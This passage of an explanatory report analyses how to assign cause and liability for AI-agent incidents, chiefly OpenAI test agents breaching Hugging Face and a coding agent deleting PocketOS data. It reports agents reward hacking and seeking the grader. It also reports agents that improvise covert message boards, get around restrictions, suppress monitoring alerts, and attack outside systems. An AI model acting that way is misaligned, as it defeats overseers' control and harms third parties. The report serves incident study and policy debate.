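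Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they could not rule out that it had misled them. Using an unrelated model would have removed this conflict of interest, but not the other errors. On the much shorter runs of LongRCA Bench, even the best combination of model and method identified the step that annotators had chosen in fewer than a third of cases. The investigators thought a person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's mistakes, but that without AI they could not have studied the incident in the time available.

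Hugging Face used AI too, and reported that analysis agents did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on its own computers. Similar filters at OpenAI hindered the outside investigators until the company gave them unfiltered access to Sol. A victim investigating without the developer's help may not get such access, so Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing a model before an incident.

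### Where the three accounts differ

Hugging Face's later timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a summary quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company recovered the agents' logs from an outside server they had used and matched them with records from its own systems. OpenAI's technical report starts in April and covers the models' training and OpenAI's response. Wijk and colleagues wrote most about the agents' reasoning and how they worked together.

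The accounts are not fully independent. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the break-in from the two companies, and their findings partly informed OpenAI's report, though they did not see that report before publication. A technical detail that appears in all three accounts may therefore come from a single source.

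Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test, and OpenAI likewise described agents looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model identified 97 that mentioned learning about or gaining access to the program that graded their work, and 89 that mentioned finding solutions or records of other agents' runs. The grader was the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

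The investigators did not check these classifications closely, and the two motives are hard to separate because an agent could use another agent's run for either purpose. But the investigators had evidence that Hugging Face lacked, since it had reconstructed the attack mainly from actions. The motive affects the remedy because hiding the solutions would not have removed the agents' interest in the grader, which they wrongly thought would read their transcripts for signs of cheating.

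The two accounts also differ on smaller points. OpenAI lists the discovery of 14 working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 UTC on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. Wijk and colleagues date the main board's first message to about 23:00 on 8 July, while OpenAI gives 16:01 for the first entry. Both times could be right, because Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that made test entries about seven hours before it wrote to anyone, and OpenAI may have dated the first test.

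### Six candidates for the responsible step

The reports contain at least six plausible starting points for the attack. The last column of this table is a judgement based on the reports, because nobody has replayed these events.

| Date | Event | Would changing it alone have prevented the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | OpenAI gives an agent in training a task it cannot complete, and the agent looks for a way around its restrictions | Probably not, since other tasks had the same fault |
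| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message on the first board | Probably not, since agents later invented other boards |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and advise that a test need not stop | Unclear |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests | Yes, at least in July |
| 8 July | An agent posts the first message on the new board | Probably not, since agents were already using another |
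| 10 July | An agent posts working Hugging Face credentials | Unclear, since they were public and other agents were looking |

The **earliest decisive error** rule applies to mistakes by agents in a single run, so an investigator first has to decide what counts as the run. If it began in May, the first candidate is the agent's attempt on 8 May to get around its restrictions. If it began with the July tests, the first candidate is the message of 8 July. Either step could qualify if the investigator assumes that every agent behaved correctly afterwards. If the investigator corrects only that step and lets the other agents continue as they were, probably neither qualifies, because another agent would have done something similar, just as either of two simultaneous delete calls would have done the damage without the other.

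According to OpenAI's timeline, a Hugging Face production system first disclosed internal information to the agents at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Until then, OpenAI could have stopped the tests, or someone could have cancelled the credentials. The inevitability rule therefore selects the request that triggered the disclosure, and that request came after all six candidates. If the harm in question is the later theft of source code, the rule selects an even later step.

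Nobody can currently use Shah's rule to find the attack's point of commitment. The rule requires rerunning the agents from each candidate step, but the main model is inaccessible, and even one realistic continuation would need hundreds of agents that could react to one another.

Suppose four other agents (an invented number) would each have found and posted the credentials if the first had not. Then k is 4, and the first agent's degree of responsibility is 1/5. The restart on 7 July has a degree of responsibility of 1, because without it those agents would not have been running.

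The restart is thus the strongest but-for cause among the six, but it is a poor answer on its own. Like Crane's request for routine work in the PocketOS case, it set the agents going. Before restarting them, OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew about. The restart was dangerous because the agents still shared a service that let them communicate and reach other systems, and because the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the earlier message board.

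The staff who handled the alert on 27 June had more specific information, having linked it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route to other systems. Stopping that one test might only have delayed the attack. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it. This erased the first message board, but agents had a new one by 8 July. The attack would probably not have happened when it did if staff had kept all such tests stopped until they understood the messages. As in a replay, whether the staff's response on 27 June counts as the responsible step depends on which alternative action it is compared with.

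Assigning blame is harder than determining how much difference each decision made. Chockler and Halpern's formula would require the probability that the people involved assigned to an attack on another company, and the reports do not provide it. The people who decided on 27 June may have thought the messages were an oddity of one test, in which case their decision would have been poor in hindsight but not reckless.

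### Behaviour that training had rewarded

OpenAI's technical report describes four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the attack:

- **Taking shortcuts.** Agents looked for ways to earn a passing score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking.
- **Using tools for unintended purposes.** When the expected tools were missing or broken, agents explored the systems around them for substitutes.
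- **Persistence.** Agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to go outside the rules.
- **Unauthorised communication.** OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and some learned to improvise channels without it.

OpenAI's evidence that training encouraged these patterns comes from a review of past runs. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it, and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that shortcuts of this kind became more common over the training runs behind the attack. In one of these runs, the frequency of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, increased sharply.

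According to NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Eric Wallace, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said that for almost every worrying behaviour in the tests, the team had found a related behaviour in training. This alone is weak evidence that training caused the behaviour, because a search through millions of runs is likely to find something similar to almost any behaviour. The rising rates and the recorded rewards are stronger evidence. In Anthropic's search, by contrast, the suspect behaviour became less common as training went on. OpenAI has not, however, described retraining the model without the faulty tasks, which would test whether they caused the behaviour.

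The benchmark also contributed. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one, perhaps partly because agents worked longer on hard tasks and so had more time to find the board. Some of the benchmark's tasks were probably impossible. Its creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent were, but OpenAI's models had produced correct answers to 78 per cent, so either the estimate is too high or the models reached some of those answers in an unintended way.

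OpenAI also names failures in its own security and oversight:

- Agents without direct internet access could still reach it through the shared service, which had vulnerabilities that nobody had known about.
- Many separate tests used the same credential for that service until early July.
- Automated monitoring of written reasoning had concentrated on OpenAI's internal coding agents and paid less attention to research tests.
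- Signs of trouble in May and June did not lead to a sufficient response.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses for customers reduced the rate at which a model attacked systems outside its task, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. These results suggest that the set-up made a large difference, but OpenAI does not name the model it tested. The reduction might have been smaller in July if the tested model was not the locked research model, which was unusually persistent.

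### Terms of access and independence

OpenAI chose the outside investigators and set the dates they could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. The investigation's scope therefore excluded the first message boards and the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

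The investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They had no direct access to the company's systems and had to ask for each dataset.

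Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions.

The investigators have several replies to the charge that OpenAI controlled the result. They took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models. OpenAI invited them back twice when they reported that their data was incomplete, and let them question nine researchers. Their report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. If OpenAI had redacted something major, the investigators could have signaled that something was missing.

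That protection covers only what the investigators saw. They received one transcript from before 7 July, and OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. But in that period staff decided not to stop the test of 27 June. The investigators do not mention this decision in their account of events. OpenAI disclosed it in its own report, which the investigators had no mandate to verify. OpenAI's assurance may have referred only to the agents' actions.

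## What reporting rules and liability law ask of a causal account

OpenAI voluntarily agreed to the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. As of December 2026, the main AI laws in Europe and the United States require only some companies to explain an incident, and none requires anyone to name a responsible step. Courts can demand more evidence, but they mostly judge what people and companies did.

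### Who has to report an incident

The EU's AI Act places its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment, policing and critical infrastructure. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically, so that people can spot risks and monitor the system. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not require the logs to be detailed enough to replay a run.

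The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to property and violations of fundamental rights. A provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 if someone has died. The link is to the system as a whole, so a provider can report on time without knowing which step went wrong.

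The provider must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For an agent, that could rule out replacing the model or rewriting its instructions before anyone has saved the old version.

Companies do not yet have to follow most of these rules. An amendment moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For systems embedded in other products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk rules, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably will have little practical effect before those dates.

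Other rules already apply to the developers of the most powerful models:

| Rule | Who must report | What the report must explain | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | The link to the system, followed by an investigation | High-risk rules postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The chain of events and a root-cause analysis | In force |
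| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A short, plain description | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A short, plain description | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Its requirement for a root-cause analysis is the closest current rule to failure attribution. A developer has to describe the model outputs that led to the incident, directly or indirectly, and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. Naming one step would therefore not be enough. The first report is due within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and updates follow until the incident is resolved.

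SB 53 defines an incident much more narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade the developer's controls can also count if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Developers have 15 days to report, compared with 72 hours under the RAISE Act.

None of these rules would normally apply to a small company that uses a coding agent, and PocketOS did not have to report the deletion under any of them. General laws can still apply. Under the EU's data protection law, for example, accidental destruction of personal data is a breach that a company may have to report, whether or not an AI agent caused it.

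The AI Act's reach is uncertain even for large developers. The Commission's AI Office judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked both companies for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales. But the Act exempts research, and both companies' agents were being tested when they attacked outsiders. Legal experts disagree about whether the exemption covers such tests.

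### Negligence when no person took the harmful step

An AI agent is not a legal person, so a claimant cannot sue it and has to connect the harm to a person or company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on a chatbot's wrong description of the airline's refund policy. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

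Negligence is the usual basis for such claims in the United States. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm of a foreseeable kind. The duty is broad in California, where the Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it as responsibility for injuries that result from a lack of ordinary care in managing one's property or person.

The breach is something a person or company did or failed to do, often before the run began. A developer might have tested an agent without adequate isolation, or a deployer might have given it a password it did not need. The agent's step still matters to the causal account, but showing that the step was a mistake does not show that anyone was careless, because even a well-tested agent will sometimes make mistakes.

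The but-for test therefore changes the defendant's conduct, and the agent then acts in the changed circumstances. Replay can supply evidence for this. Let p₁ be the rate of harm when the agent runs in the original set-up, and p₀ the rate in a set-up that a careful defendant would have used. If the replays are faithful to the original run, then:

probability that care would have prevented this harm ≥ (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

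Suppose a narrower token lowers the rate of harm from 90 to 10 per cent. The probability that it would have prevented the harm is then at least 0.8/0.9, or 89 per cent. That would be strong evidence in a civil case, where the claimant normally has to show that causation is more likely than not. If the rate fell only to 50 per cent, the minimum would be 44 per cent, which would not be enough on its own. The rate has to fall by more than half for the minimum to exceed 50 per cent. Some US courts use the same arithmetic for drugs and chemicals when they ask whether exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease.

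Foreseeability usually concerns the general kind of harm, so a claimant need not show that anyone predicted the exact sequence of tool calls. California relies heavily on foreseeability in the suit it filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Only the incidents before the attack can show that OpenAI should have foreseen it.

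California is suing OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, so the state does not have to prove negligence towards a particular victim. It alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its testing. Neither claim depends on which of the hundreds of agents took the decisive step. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

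Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that its agents acted alone, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen what they would do.

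Even without that defence, a claimant must prove the rest of the claim. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer crime law, which covers someone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission or causes such access. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the nonprofit relies on the new law to attribute the hacking to the company. But a court may ask what people at OpenAI knew, since the agents' written reasoning shows at most what the agents had worked out. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

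Some US lawmakers want to make developers more directly liable. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

### The EU's new product liability rules

In the EU, an injured person may soon be able to claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products and explicitly includes software. Member states have to apply it by 9 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 specifies that it covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive.

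Suppose somebody buys a new agent for a home computer and it erases the only copy of their family photographs. The directive covers the destruction of data that people do not use for professional purposes. The owner has to show that the agent was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the loss. Several rules make this easier:

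- **Disclosure.** If the owner presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can require the manufacturer to present the material in an understandable form.
- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.
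- **Presumed causation.** Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such damage is typical of the defect.
- **Technical complexity.** If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, the owner only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it.

The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. It might replay the run to show that the photographs would have been lost even if the agent had worked properly. But the owner can win without knowing whether the agent went wrong when it planned the deletion or when it ran the command.

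Identifying the responsible step is more useful in a dispute between companies. If the company that sells the agent and the developer of its model are both liable, the owner can recover the full amount from either, and whichever pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law. The model's developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design or the seller's instructions. Evidence that the model output a request for confirmation and the harness discarded it would support that defence.

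The directive has large gaps for agents used at work. Only natural persons have a right to compensation, and the rules exclude professional data and property used exclusively for professional purposes. They also don't cover financial losses that occur without one of the listed kinds of damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts these rules with JPMorgan's decision to leave losses from its AI agent with the customer.

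Logs may be deleted before an injured person sues. That person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the liable company, up to a limit of ten years after the product went on the market. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and only for high-risk systems. A manufacturer has to disclose evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so the presumption for non-disclosure may not apply to a log it deleted long before the claim. That would weaken the presumption, which is meant to help people who cannot see how the product works.

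The directive also depends on national laws. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament. In general, a person cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so claimants in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate planned AI Liability Directive, which was meant to make fault-based claims easier. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split in the European Parliament over whether to bring it back.

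### Tests for technical evidence

Before a jury in a US federal court can hear an expert's causal analysis, the judge must decide whether the expert's method is reliable. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors judges can consider: whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and its acceptance among experts. Since December 2023, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has stated explicitly that the party offering the testimony must show that it is more likely than not reliable.

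An error rate from a benchmark would not be enough to show that the method is reliable. The rates measured so far on long runs are high, and the court would also ask whether the benchmark runs resemble the one in dispute. An opposing expert who repeats the analysis and identifies a different step has a good argument that the method is unreliable, even though reproducibility is not a separate *Daubert* factor.

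The two suits against OpenAI are in California's state courts, which apply a different test. A party relying on a new scientific technique must show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts it and that the expert followed the correct procedures. That would be difficult for failure attribution, because its researchers have not agreed on which step they are looking for. An expert who compares logs or explains how a token worked would have less trouble, because these methods are familiar.

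A party might also offer a language model's analysis without an expert to defend it. A proposed federal rule, Rule 707, would apply the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to such machine-generated evidence. The judiciary took public comments on the proposal from August 2025 to February 2026. Under the timetable for federal rules, it could not take effect before 1 December 2027.

Courts have more settled rules for the logs themselves. Federal rules let a qualified person certify that a copy of electronic data matches the original, typically by comparing hashes. Like a hash chain, this certification does not show that the original log was complete. The PocketOS agent's "confession" would probably not count as a legal admission by Anysphere or Anthropic, because legal admissions come from people or from those who speak for them.

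### Why aviation separates safety from blame

Air accident investigators work under different rules from courts. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The main reason is that pilots, airlines and manufacturers are more likely to disclose their mistakes if investigators are not building a case against them.

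US law protects this separation by barring the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, including the Board's finding of probable cause, in a civil suit for damages arising from the accident. The Board's regulations do let parties use its investigators' factual reports. The investigators can also testify about what they observed, but they can't give opinions about the cause. Families can therefore sue, but their own experts have to argue the cause from the evidence.

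The suits against OpenAI give AI companies a reason to want similar protection. California's complaint cites the company's own reports that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A company that expects its findings to appear in a complaint may publish fewer of them, or investigate less. A safety report also has a different purpose from a lawsuit. It should list every factor that someone could change, including lawful and sensible decisions, and readers could mistake that for a list of wrongdoers.

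The argument against copying aviation is that AI lacks the institutions that make the separation fair. The NTSB is independent and can compel evidence, and aircraft must carry recorders. On international flights, passengers can recover damages up to a set limit without proving fault. People harmed by an AI agent have no equivalent scheme, and the developer often holds the only complete record. When California subpoenaed OpenAI, the company sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents, according to the state's complaint. A privilege for safety reports could make it even harder for victims to learn what happened.

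One possible compromise, based on the US aviation rule, is to keep the investigators' conclusions out of court but let courts use the logs and the chronology. For AI, this would work only if companies had to keep adequate records and an independent body could obtain them. If the developer controls the investigation, keeping its conclusions out of court would mainly benefit the developer.

### What each party would have to show over PocketOS

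The new EU directive would not help PocketOS, because PocketOS is a company, the data it lost was professional, and the software involved was released before December 2026. If it instead sued for negligence under California law, it would first have to overcome the contracts, which may limit the suppliers' liability, and a rule that often bars businesses' negligence claims for purely financial losses. Because Railway restored the data, the claim would mostly concern the weekend's disruption.

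**Railway**, the hosting company, is the defendant for whom the agent's steps matter least, and a claim against it would not require choosing between step 2 and step 4. PocketOS would have to show that a careful provider would have delayed deletions through its API. It could point to the delay in the dashboard and to the other customer's lost volume. Crane also noted that Railway had promoted its connection for AI agents the day before the deletion, which suggests that the company expected agents to use its systems. Railway's later repair is less useful, because US courts generally do not accept repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, though they may accept them for other purposes, such as showing that a delay was feasible.

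Railway would reply that it offered narrower tokens and that the request included a valid token. Abdelwahab explained that customers' automated deployment systems had long relied on the API to carry out commands immediately. Railway could use this to argue that the design was reasonable when people wrote most of those commands, but it would also have to explain why deletion needed to be irreversible.

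**Anysphere**, which makes Cursor, would have to answer for the guardrails it advertised. Crane reports that a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in a related safeguard in December 2025, which could help show that a failure was foreseeable. Step 5 is the important step here, because PocketOS must show that a working guardrail would have caught the delete call. Anysphere would want to show that the advertised protection did not cover this kind of command, or that PocketOS had allowed commands to run without approval. Both arguments depend on Cursor's settings and logs rather than on why the model chose deletion.

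A named step would help most in a claim against Anthropic, the model's developer. PocketOS would need evidence that careful training or testing would have made the harmful behaviour less likely. The relevant tests would cover destructive actions if the claim rested on step 2, and credentials if it rested on step 4. One bad run could not establish carelessness, but replays with the same model could show how often it behaved this way, and comparisons with similar models could show whether that rate was unusual. Anthropic could answer that Cursor chose the tools and instructions, and that PocketOS's token and Railway's API turned a bad decision into a loss.

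The car rental firms could sue **PocketOS**. Because it "used" the AI, California's new law would bar it from arguing that the agent caused the harm autonomously. The firms would ask why a powerful token was in a readable file and why the newest backup outside Railway was three months old. Crane's best answer is that Railway had not made the token's powers clear. The agent's sequence of decisions would hardly matter to that dispute.

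The same facts could reduce what PocketOS recovers from its suppliers. To use invented figures, if a jury valued its loss at $100,000 and found it 30 per cent at fault, it would receive at most $70,000. A jury sets such percentages by comparing how carelessly each party behaved and how much its conduct contributed to the loss, so no calculation over the agent's steps can determine them.
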